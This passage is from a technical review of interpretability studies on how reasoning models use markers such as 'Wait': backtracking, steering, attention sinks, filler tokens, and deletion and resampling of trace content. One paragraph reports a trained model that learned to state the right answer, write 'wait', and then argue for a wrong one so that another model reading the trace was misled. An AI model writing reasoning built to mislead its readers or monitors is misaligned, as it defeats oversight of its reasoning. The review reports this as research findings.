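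It still shortened traces. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used 43.2% fewer tokens, and its accuracy barely changed, from 95.15% to 95.07%. On MATH-500, the same strength reduced tokens by 32.2% and accuracy by 2.2 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more accuracy, including 7.7 points on high-school computer science questions.

In the Llama model, reflection steps made up 23.2% of the tokens on GSM8K, but steering removed 48.5% of all tokens. More than half of that reduction must have come from steps that Yan and colleagues had not labelled as reflection. Some of those steps may have continued a check that began in an earlier step, but the direction probably also makes the model terser in general.

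Yan and colleagues argue that uncertainty triggers reflection. In the Llama model, the average entropy within a step was 0.73 when the next step was reflection and 0.60 when it was not. That difference is real but modest, and the two groups overlap heavily. They also used the reflection direction in the models' internal states to predict whether an answer was correct, with some success in two of three models. But they took those states from the end of the reasoning, after all reflection had ended, so this result can't show what triggered it.

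### Changing an answer without writing anything

Some models can reverse a decision without any marker. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that does extra computation before it writes a word by passing a hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. Because its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, the output head can produce a valid prediction after each pass.

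Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 25 times, and recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

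The new answer was right in 52% of these reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without it. If that is a relative difference, accuracy without backtracking was about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, worse than guessing. The comparison doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, because the questions on which the model backtracked may differ from the others. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time. Every abandoned answer was one of the three wrong options, so either the model never gave up a right answer or the researchers left those cases out.

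In principle, then, a model doesn't need a marker to change course. But an ordinary reasoning model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it has to write each token. It may need written text for longer revisions even if it could make short ones internally. Cui and Ye didn't test an ordinary model, and they observed Huginn's states without altering them.

### How much happens before the marker

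The model's internal state always sets the probability of "Wait" before the word is sampled, but the random draw can still affect whether it appears. When the model has just proposed an answer, the draw seems to matter little. Cheng and colleagues found that the probability of a backtracking word at these positions was usually either below 10% or above 90%, so at most of them the model had in effect settled whether to write one before sampling.

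It is less clear how much earlier backtracking is determined. The value axis dropped just before backtracking, and Ward and colleagues' best vector came from the sentence before it. But an early state can help predict backtracking without determining it, just as a question's difficulty predicts it before the model has written anything. Ward and colleagues also added their vector throughout generation, including at the position that produces the backtracking word, so their experiment can't show when backtracking was determined.

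Steering shows that a state can cause backtracking, but not that it normally does. Cheng and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, and it matters more because their interventions were large. In their main test at single positions, they added a vector as long as an average hidden state, and the model may never produce anything like that on its own. Their later experiments are more reassuring, because steering with a vector a tenth as long still shortened traces.

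Without steering, a backtracking word was less likely at states further along the confidence direction in all three of Cheng and colleagues' models, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. In Olmo and Qwen3, these states were also more likely to belong to a final proposal. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that correlation was zero, even though steering changed backtracking more in this model than in the other two. Steering along a direction can evidently have a large effect on backtracking even when the direction is a poor predictor of when the model will stop. Models also sometimes stop without confidence, writing that they have spent long enough and will go with their current answer.

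A better test would remove the natural signal at a position where the model was about to backtrack, and add nothing else. Zhu and colleagues came closest, because their formula changes a state only to the extent that it already contains the reflection direction. Their method shortened responses by roughly a seventh to a third on mathematics, which suggests that the models use the direction to some extent. But they applied it at every token and reported response length, not how often the model backtracked, so part of the reduction could come from terser writing, as in ReflCtrl.

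## What later text reads from a marker: attention, stored context and filler tokens

Once the model has written "Wait", all later positions can attend to the word. The marker could help later text by storing information about the reasoning so far at its position, or just by giving the model one more position to compute in. Attention maps are easy to misread, though they seem the natural place to look for stored information.

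### Attention sinks

Language models attend heavily to some tokens that have no bearing on what they are writing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found them while trying to reduce the memory a model uses to store the keys and values of every earlier token. The obvious way to do this is to keep only the most recent keys and values. The table shows how that affected Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a long book. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

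| Tokens the model could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The meaning of a book's opening words can hardly matter to a sentence thousands of tokens later, and line breaks worked almost as well in their place. Xiao and colleagues explain the attention to these first tokens by the rule that attention weights must add up to one. Even when no earlier token is relevant, a head's attention has to go somewhere, and the first few tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

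*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers. The figure was 4.8% with a gate that lets each attention head shrink its own output. Some recent models, including Kimi K3, have such gates, so attention patterns found in older models may not hold for them.

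A head can also behave differently on different kinds of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that spreads its attention widely on computer code but puts nearly all of it on the first token in Wikipedia articles. The head is apparently useful for code but not for ordinary prose. The paper also proves that ordinary softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing.

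This explanation fits the first token well, because that token can't attend to later text and so can't store anything about it. "Wait" in the middle of a trace is different, because its position can attend to the question and all the reasoning so far. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the emergence of sinks at later positions among the things that the theory of unneeded attention doesn't yet explain.

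A second theory treats some sinks as a kind of store. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, propose that a sink "catches" the attention of later tokens, "tags" them by adding something to their hidden states, and "releases" the tags for deeper layers to use. They found that in one head with two sinks, the outputs fell into groups according to which sink each token had attended to, and the same groups were visible in deeper layers. Such a sink could mark a stretch of text as belonging together.

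### Attention weight and contribution

Position $t$ receives $\alpha_{t,j} v_j$ from position $j$, so the size of the contribution depends on both the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ and the value vector $v_j$. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a token whose value vector has length 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 on another whose value vector has length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.04. The second contributes one of length 0.2, which is five times as long, even though it gets an eighth of the attention. High attention to "wait" is therefore not evidence that later text uses anything from it.

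Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a test. Suppose a head gives a sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can contribute at most $\epsilon V$ between them, so

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $V = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.16. A sink that only absorbs attention must therefore have a small value vector. To pass something on, a sink needs a larger one, and every position that attends mainly to it will receive much the same vector.

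Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in image models. In DINOv2-G, sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had vectors of normal length. Setting the small value vectors to zero made little difference, whereas removing the contribution of the other sinks changed the model's output. Image models let every position attend to every other, so the proportions may be quite different in a language model, but the test would work the same way.

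Measuring a token's importance by blocking attention to it can mislead. In one of their results, blocking attention to a sink with a small value vector was disruptive, even though the sink contributed almost nothing. The weights still have to add up to one, so the attention goes to other tokens, and the head adds something where it would have added almost nothing. Blocking isn't always disruptive. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing sinks in the image part of the input to models that read both images and text mostly moved the attention to the sink in the text, and the answers hardly changed. A blocking experiment on "wait" would need to check where the attention went. Setting the value vector to zero and leaving the weights alone avoids the problem.

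### Context stored at punctuation

There is fairly good evidence that tokens with little content of their own hold information about the text before them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took the hidden states of a single token from all layers, combined them into one vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. The score for token $i$ is

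$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the words before it. A lower score means a better reconstruction. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in every model family they tried, and nouns were among the highest.

The trained copy may recover information that the original model never uses. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore also deleted low-content tokens from test questions. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without common function words. Even when they deleted only tokens that GPT-4o classified as removable without changing the meaning, all four models they tested lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points on MMLU and on a test of facts scattered through long texts. Part of this loss is probably unrelated to storage, because text without its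 small words is unlike a model's training data, and the model may process it less well.

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) left the text intact but restricted which earlier tokens the model could attend to. Each position could attend only to the first few tokens, the most recent ones, and all separators, meaning marks such as commas, full stops and line breaks. The model could therefore get information from a distant sentence only through that sentence's separators. With this restriction, Llama-3-8B did about as well as usual on worked solutions to GSM8K problems while storing less than half of the usual keys and values. The separators didn't have to carry all the relevant information, though, because the model could still attend to recent tokens, which may cover much of what matters in a short solution.

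These findings concern markers only indirectly. In "20 bits. Wait, is that always the case?", the marker has a full stop on one side and a comma on the other. Under the *SepLLM* scheme, the model would keep both punctuation marks and lose access to "Wait" itself as soon as the word was no longer recent. That might do no harm, but Chen and colleagues tested models that seldom write "wait", so nobody can tell from their results. (Methods that prune a reasoning model's memory have to make the same choice about which tokens to keep.)

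The Wikipedia study is a little more relevant for some markers. Its labels appear to follow the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme that groups words like "because" and "since" with prepositions. Prepositions were also among the tokens that gave good reconstructions. "Wait" would count as a verb or an interjection, and encyclopedia articles hardly ever use it as a marker.

A model can learn to attend to a new token at a sentence boundary. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on text with a special delimiter after every sentence. They measured how much attention the last token of each sentence gave to earlier tokens. The delimiters drew much more than the average token, and more than full stops or line breaks. "Wait" appears at sentence boundaries throughout the training of reasoning models, so they could learn to attend to it in a similar way. But the study measured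 only attention weights, and a delimiter with a tiny value vector could draw the same attention while contributing little to later tokens.

### Attention to and from "Wait"

The best-known claim about attention to "wait" is based on one test sentence. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the sentence "Wait, let me double-check to ensure I haven't misread the problem" to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family. They averaged the attention over all heads in layers 9 and 26. The reasoning model gave much more attention to "Wait" than the chat model did, and the researchers concluded that its training had overfitted it to words of reflection.

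"Wait" is also the first word of the sentence, where language models normally have their attention sinks. Both models read the same sentence, so position alone can't explain the difference between them. But the reasoning model may have a stronger sink near the start of a text, whatever the first word is. Replacing "Wait" with "Yes", or putting the sentence in the middle of a real trace, would show whether the word matters.

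Ge and colleagues also report higher scores for "double-check", which comes later in the sentence. For this they rely on the raw scores $q_t \cdot k_j$, before the model converts them to weights. Adding the same constant to all of a position's raw scores leaves its weights unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Raw scores can therefore be higher in one model than in another even if both distribute their attention in exactly the same way.

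*AlphaOne* (2025) examined what "Wait" itself attends to. The researchers replaced the token after a paragraph break with "Wait" and measured attention in the last layer. "Wait" consistently attended more to the earlier reasoning than the original token did. The paper suggests that this encourages the model to reflect on what it has written.

This is at most weak evidence for the storage theory. A position has to read the earlier reasoning before it can store any of it, but whatever "Wait" collects in the last layer can affect only the choice of the next token, usually a comma. The same measurement in a middle layer would be more relevant.

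There seems to be no published test of whether "wait" is an attention sink in the middle of a trace. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to whole sentences, which can't isolate the marker. A direct test would need three measurements on ordinary traces:

1. How much attention later positions give to "Wait", compared with the full stop before it, the comma after it, and other words that open sentences.
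2. The length of its value vectors in the heads that attend to it most.
3. How the rest of the trace changes when researchers set those value vectors to zero.

If "Wait" only absorbs unneeded attention, the first number would be high, the second low and the third near zero. If the word stores something that later text uses, the third would be substantial, even if the first was modest.

### The tag that ends the reasoning

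Researchers have looked more closely at a different token, the tag that closes a model's reasoning before it writes its answer. *SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined how distilled DeepSeek models answered a GSM8K problem. In layer 29, the answer's attention was concentrated on this tag, with very little on the reasoning itself. The paper concludes that the model compresses its reasoning into the tag and then uses the tag to write its answer.

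They support this with a measure called saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss $L$ (how badly the model predicts the text) with respect to that weight. For a set $M$ of query and key positions, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{(t,j) \in M} \alpha_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{t,j}}$$

This approximates how much worse the predictions would be without the attention in $M$, so it is better evidence of use than the weights alone. Saliency was negligible for the direct path from the reasoning to the answer but high for the path through the tag.

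The two pieces of evidence don't fit together well. Saliency was highest in the first two layers and low on every path by layer 20. The striking attention pattern comes from layer 29, where attention hardly matters by the researchers' own measure. At that depth, the tag could well be a place for unneeded attention.

GSM8K is also a poor benchmark for finding reasoning that the answer depends on. Two of the three models scored slightly higher on it when they skipped the reasoning (88.1% without it and 87.6% with it for the 7B model, 80.5% and 78.5% for the 8B model). They still wrote a few hundred tokens after the tag, enough to solve an easy problem from the question alone. We would therefore expect a weak link between reasoning and answer whether or not the tag stores anything.

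Li, Cai and colleagues turned their observation into a method for stopping reasoning early, which inserts the tag once it ranks high enough among the likely next tokens. Across four benchmarks, all three models kept roughly their usual accuracy with less than half the tokens. This suggests that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary, but the result doesn't depend on the tag storing information.

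The paper suggests that "Therefore" and "Thus" may do the same job in models without a closing tag, but Li, Cai and colleagues don't test this. One reason to doubt it is that the tag occurs once per trace, always at the same stage, so training can give its position a fixed role. But a trace may contain dozens of "therefores", most of them in the middle of the reasoning.

### Filler tokens

A marker might also help without storing anything about its own meaning. Each extra token gets its own pass through the layers, and later positions can read the results. If this is what matters, any token would work equally well. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens, such as rows of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer while preventing the model from writing out any reasoning.

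*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to recall a fact and add a number to it, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | not given |
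| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name that the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters also helped with the one-fact task, but by about ten points less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because computation at those positions can't use a question that comes later.

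Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the filler positions held anything specific to the question. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the first question into the second. Before the copying, the first question's answer typically ranked 96th among the model's predictions for the second question. Afterwards it ranked 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. Dots can therefore carry content that the answer depends on, unlike attention sinks that merely absorb attention. Researchers could run the same experiment with "Wait", using traces that differ only in what came before it.

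Filler still isn't equivalent to written reasoning. Information from one filler position reaches the next only by moving up through the layers, so more filler lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. Brauer and colleagues saw signs of this in the equation task. With filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model writes a result down, that result goes back in at the bottom layer, and the model can build on it. A sampled "Wait" also goes back in, but it contains no numbers.

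### No gain in some models

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 large models and found much less consistent results. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them without filler and with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, on 1,000 problems per task.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
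| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The two Qwen models didn't improve on either task, and GLM-5's small gain on arithmetic wasn't statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but researchers can't put filler into its responses through its interface, so the figure may partly reflect which responses they could count.

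The type of filler mattered too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types, including lists of animals, digits of pi and the Fibonacci numbers. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but other types did. The types that did the most harm when the prompt contained no worked examples tended to help the most when it contained ten.

Filler made up of lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and began to write at length. This large effect had nothing to do with extra computation. "Wait" could easily act in the same way, as a cue to start checking.

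A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model computed anything at the filler positions. In one test with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so they had no access to the question. Accuracy on multiplication still improved. They suggest that the filler may have redistributed attention or shifted the positions of other tokens. This means that "an extra step" covers at least two mechanisms. It doesn't contradict the transplant results, which come from other models and tasks.

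Neither study's results apply closely to a single "Wait". The studies used from five to several hundred filler items, while "Wait" and its comma add two tokens to a trace that may have thousands. When Baherwani and colleagues copied hidden states from a helpful type of filler into a less helpful one, copying a single position wasn't enough to transfer the benefit. A reasoning model can also write at length before it answers, so it isn't short of positions like a model that must answer at once. And in ordinary generation, "Wait" usually replaces another word, such as "So", that would have given the model the same extra position.

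### Separating the extra step from the word

The extra-step explanation matters most when someone inserts a marker, because the result is often compared with inserting nothing. A fair comparison needs other insertions of about the same length at the same points. If "Wait," helps only by adding positions, a neutral opener such as "Next," should help just as much. If its meaning matters, "Hold on," should have a similar effect to "Wait," and "Next," should not. Dots are a less suitable control inside a trace because they are unusual there and might themselves disturb the model.

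Kou and colleagues found that "Wait," and "Hold on," led to far more revisions than "Next,". An extra step can't explain that difference. But revising more often doesn't necessarily change how often the model gets the right answer.

Liu, Li and Xu made a similar comparison for their sentence delimiters and measured accuracy. Delimiters in the prompt and its worked examples raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 73.9% to 81.7%, though DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 95.0% to 95.3%. The same number of delimiters at random positions gave only a small gain, so most of the benefit came from their placement rather than their number. Tag-like symbols worked best, while the word "and" often did worse, perhaps because the model couldn't distinguish it from part of the sentence.

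Even with the right openers, accuracy could differ for two reasons. "Wait," might lead the model to write a different next sentence, or the model might use information stored at the marker's position when it writes later text. Researchers could separate these by forcing the same next sentence, such as "is that always the case?", after every opener and letting the model continue from there. Any remaining difference would have to come from the opener's own tokens or from their effect on how the model processes the fixed sentence.

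A model may give "wait" a meaning other than its ordinary one. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with a reward for answering correctly, minus the probability that the untrained model would reach the right answer from the same trace. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word like "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The untrained model followed the argument to the wrong answer, but the trained model still gave the right one. Baherwani and colleagues think the trained model used the marker to locate the right answer. It might equally have learned to trust whichever answer came first. Deleting the marker while keeping the rest of the trace would distinguish between these explanations.

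## Deleting tokens and resampling sentences in finished traces

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a marker by deleting it from a finished trace. They can also return to the start of a sentence, have the model write something else, and see what answers the new traces reach. Numbers matter far more than words like "so" in deletion experiments, but sentences that express doubt or change the plan are among the most important in resampling experiments. Both can be true of the same trace, because a word can influence which sentence the model writes next and then have no further effect.

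### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, developed a deletion method called greedy pruning. It starts with a question $Q$, a finished trace $R$ and its answer $A$, and repeats three steps:

1. Delete each remaining token in turn and compute the probability of the answer without it.
2. Permanently remove the token whose deletion leaves the answer most probable.
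3. Start again with the shorter trace, unless it has reached the target length.

If $K$ is the set of tokens still in the trace, the next one to go is

$$i^\star = \arg\max_{i \in K}\ \log P(A \mid Q, R_{K \setminus \{i\}})$$

Suppose the answer is 20 and the trace is "So 20, yes 20", which has five tokens including the comma. The table gives made-up probabilities of the answer after each possible deletion.

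| Token deleted | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| first "20" | 0.96 | already gone |
| "," | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "yes" | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| second "20" | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The procedure deletes the first "20" to begin with, because the model can still copy the answer from the second one. It deletes "So" next, because deleting the remaining "20" would now do a lot of damage. If the target is 60% of the tokens, the procedure stops there. An early deletion therefore shows only that the rest of the trace could make up for the token at that point, not that the token held nothing useful. This happens in real traces too. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür ranked all the tokens once, using the full trace, that ranking predicted later deletions worse than rankings they recomputed as they deleted tokens.

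In their main experiments, they used a stricter objective, $\log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$, which also includes the probability of the remaining reasoning. They applied it to traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they had another model sort the tokens into six classes and compared each class with random deletion.

| Class | Examples | How often it survives |
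|---|---|---|
| Symbolic mathematics | digits, operators, currency signs | far more than chance |
| Narration and structure | "so", "first", "let's", "we need to" | close to chance |
| Names and units | "Natalia", "pages" | close to chance |
| Grammar | articles, prepositions, punctuation | close to chance |
| Arithmetic in words | "half", "total", "remaining" | less than chance |
| Pronouns and references | "she", "it", "this" | much less than chance until late |

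Narration is clearly less important than symbols by this measure, but it isn't the least important kind of token. Deleting words like "so" and "first" affects the model about as much as deleting a random token, and deleting pronouns affects it less. These are averages for whole classes, so a few important markers could be hidden among many unimportant ones.

The stricter objective probably exaggerates the gap. It adds up the log-probabilities of all remaining tokens, so deleting a token also removes its term from the sum. Deleting a token with a probability of 25% raises the total by 2 bits, before any effect on the other tokens, while deleting one with a probability of 99% raises it by almost nothing. The method therefore tends to remove surprising words and keep predictable ones, and digits in a calculation are often predictable. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür counted only the probability of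 the answer, symbolic mathematics was still kept more often than chance, but by a smaller margin.

They also tried the opposite rule, which keeps the least predictable tokens. It kept more narration and fewer symbols than chance would, and weaker models learned less from the shortened traces. This fits the findings on entropy, because a marker can be hard to predict even if it is little needed once the trace is finished.

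The researchers trained a small network to predict the deletion scores from attention. Its input was the average attention each token received from later tokens, separately for every head. On new problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. Adding up the attention was a much poorer guide to deletion, judging by the fact that weaker models learned little from traces shortened that way. The network may have learned which heads are informative, or to recognise digits by the kind of attention they get.

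The biggest limitation of this evidence is that neither model is a reasoning model. Li, Cao and colleagues found almost no reasoning keywords in the responses of a larger Qwen2.5 chat model, so the narration class probably contains hardly any "waits". All the traces also reached the right answer, which excludes the cases where there was most for a "wait" to correct. The main obstacle to repeating the experiment on long traces is the compute required, because the number of evaluations grows with the square of the length. A trace of 4,200 tokens would need about 280 times as many evaluations as a GSM8K trace of 250.

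### Necessity and sufficiency of a hidden state

Deleting a token changes the text that the model reads. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, left the text alone and changed hidden states instead. They defined two scores for the hidden state $h_i$ of each token in a trace $c$, where $x$ is the question and $a$ the correct answer:

$$\text{necessity}_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c \text{ with } h_i = 0)$$

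$$\text{sufficiency}_i = \log p(a \mid x \text{ with } h_i \text{ copied in}) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

To measure a token's necessity, researchers set its hidden state $h_i$ to zero and record the loss. To measure its sufficiency, they give the model the question without any reasoning, copy $h_i$ into the last position before the answer, and record the gain.

The two scores were unrelated. On 100 MATH traces with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their average rank correlation was −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by one score included 28% of the top 30% by the other, about what two random lists would share. But tokens chosen by either score preserved or restored the answer better than random tokens did, so the scores seem to measure different kinds of importance rather than noise.

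One example from GSM8K suggests why. The trace computes $4 × 30 = $120 and concludes that someone "spends $120". Necessity was high for the numbers and the result, while sufficiency was high for tokens about buying and spending, currency signs and equals signs. The hidden state at the dollar sign just before "120" already leads the model to write "120", so copying that state to the point where the model has to answer would produce the same number. "Therefore" seldom comes right before the answer, so it would tend to score low even if it had prompted the model to state its conclusion.

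Zhao and colleagues combined the two scores to shorten traces. When they kept half the tokens in GSM8K traces, 75% of numbers and 66% of mathematical operators remained. They describe "therefore" and "so" as surprising but "information-light". The scores support that description only in a limited sense, because they are gradient-based estimates computed one layer at a time, and the models were again small and instruction-tuned.

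Both this study and the one on greedy pruning also measure the probability of an answer that the trace has usually already stated. A number may be important because the model can copy it. These measurements would miss the contribution of a word that helped the model find that number earlier.

### Which tokens the answer attends to

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied two models that often write markers, the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama versions of R1-Distill. They scored each token by the total attention it received from the final answer. Attention alone is weak evidence that a model uses a token, so they also tested the ranking by deleting tokens. Given only the question and the top 30% of the trace's tokens, the models answered almost as accurately as with the full trace, while randomly chosen tokens helped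 much less.

High-scoring tokens were more often content words, while low-scoring ones were mostly function words. Guo and colleagues infer that low-scoring words help build a sentence but can be dropped once it is complete. That is plausible, but we can learn little about markers from this result. The content class consists of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper names, so it includes "however", "therefore" and often "wait". The function class includes numerals and mathematical symbols, even though these were the most important tokens in the other studies.

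In their second experiment, which is more relevant, they trained a small predictor to estimate each token's score while the model was still writing, and used it to discard the keys and values of low-scoring tokens. They always kept those of the question and the most recent tokens. Peak memory for keys and values fell by a factor of 3.3 to 5.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval was 86.1% to 88.1%, compared with 86.0% to 89.0% with everything kept. Keeping separators instead, as in *SepLLM*, lowered accuracy to 74.5%, so punctuation doesn't hold enough of the earlier reasoning on problems like these.

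Under this scheme, a "Wait" is always available while the model writes the next few words, but may be discarded later. The good results therefore fit the idea that many words matter only briefly. How often "wait" is discarded is unclear, since the study's word classes don't separate it from other verbs. Discarding its keys and values also can't remove information that nearby positions have already drawn from it.

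### Forced answers and full continuations

Deletion experiments keep the rest of the trace fixed. Resampling lets it change. For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues chose ten MATH problems that their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, which gave 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. They then measured how much each sentence changed the distribution of final answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

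$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution without the sentence and $q$ the distribution with it. If two answers are equally likely without the sentence, and 90% and 10% likely with it, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the sentence changes nothing, it is zero.

There were two ways to obtain the distributions. For forced-answer importance, the researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and sampled 100 answers. For counterfactual importance, they let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each point. If the model wrote a sentence $T$ in place of the original sentence $S$, they used that continuation only if $T$ differed enough from $S$ in meaning:

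$$\text{importance}(S) = D\big(p(A \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A \mid S)\big)$$

Sentences that carried out computations had the highest forced-answer importance, while sentences that made plans or managed uncertainty (which includes backtracking) had the highest counterfactual importance.

The results don't conflict. Suppose a model is about to give up on a wrong method and writes "maybe I can calculate the value in decimal". Several sentences later, it finishes the calculation and writes "so it needs 19 bits". The table gives made-up chances of a right answer before and after each sentence.

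| Sentence | If forced to answer at once | If allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe I can calculate the value in decimal" | 5% → 5% | 40% → 85% |
| "So it needs 19 bits" | 10% → 95% | 97% → 98% |

The plan doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately, because the calculation hasn't happened yet, but it makes the calculation very likely. By the time the model states the result, it would almost certainly have reached that result without the last sentence, so that sentence has little counterfactual importance. The real 20-bit trace follows this pattern, and forced answers didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13.

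Counterfactual importance can't isolate the effect of the word "wait", because the filter only keeps replacement sentences that differ in meaning from the original. "Is that always the case?" means nearly the same as "Wait, is that always the case?", so the researchers probably would not have counted it as a replacement. A backtracking sentence gets a high score because of what the whole sentence does, and it might do the same without "wait".

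The scores for single sentences are also noisy. With 100 continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. The averages for sentence types are more reliable, but they come from only ten problems.

### Receiver heads and blocked attention

Bogdan and colleagues then looked inside the model for signs of the same importance. For each attention head, they calculated the average attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They used the term "receiver heads" for the heads whose attention was most concentrated on a few sentences.

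The heads with concentrated attention were fairly consistent from problem to problem, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data. The top 16 heads also tended to pick out the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though this was only somewhat higher than the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones.

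Bogdan and colleagues also compared two measures of a sentence's effect on later sentences. One blocks attention to the sentence, and the other uses resampling to estimate how much the sentence changes the chance that a later one appears. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five places apart, the average rose to 0.34. This makes sense because blocking attention measures mostly direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

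The researchers consider these correlations substantial given the noise and the differences between the methods. The consistency of the correlations suggests a real connection. But a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so two methods may well disagree about how important a particular sentence is. They agree better about types of sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the receiver-head result may partly reflect where sentences occur in the trace.

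### Choosing the next sentence and reading it later

A short formula separates a marker's influence on the next sentence from any use that later text makes of it. Let $m$ be the opening word and $s$ the rest of its sentence. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid m) = \sum_s P(s \mid m)\,P(\text{right} \mid m, s)$$

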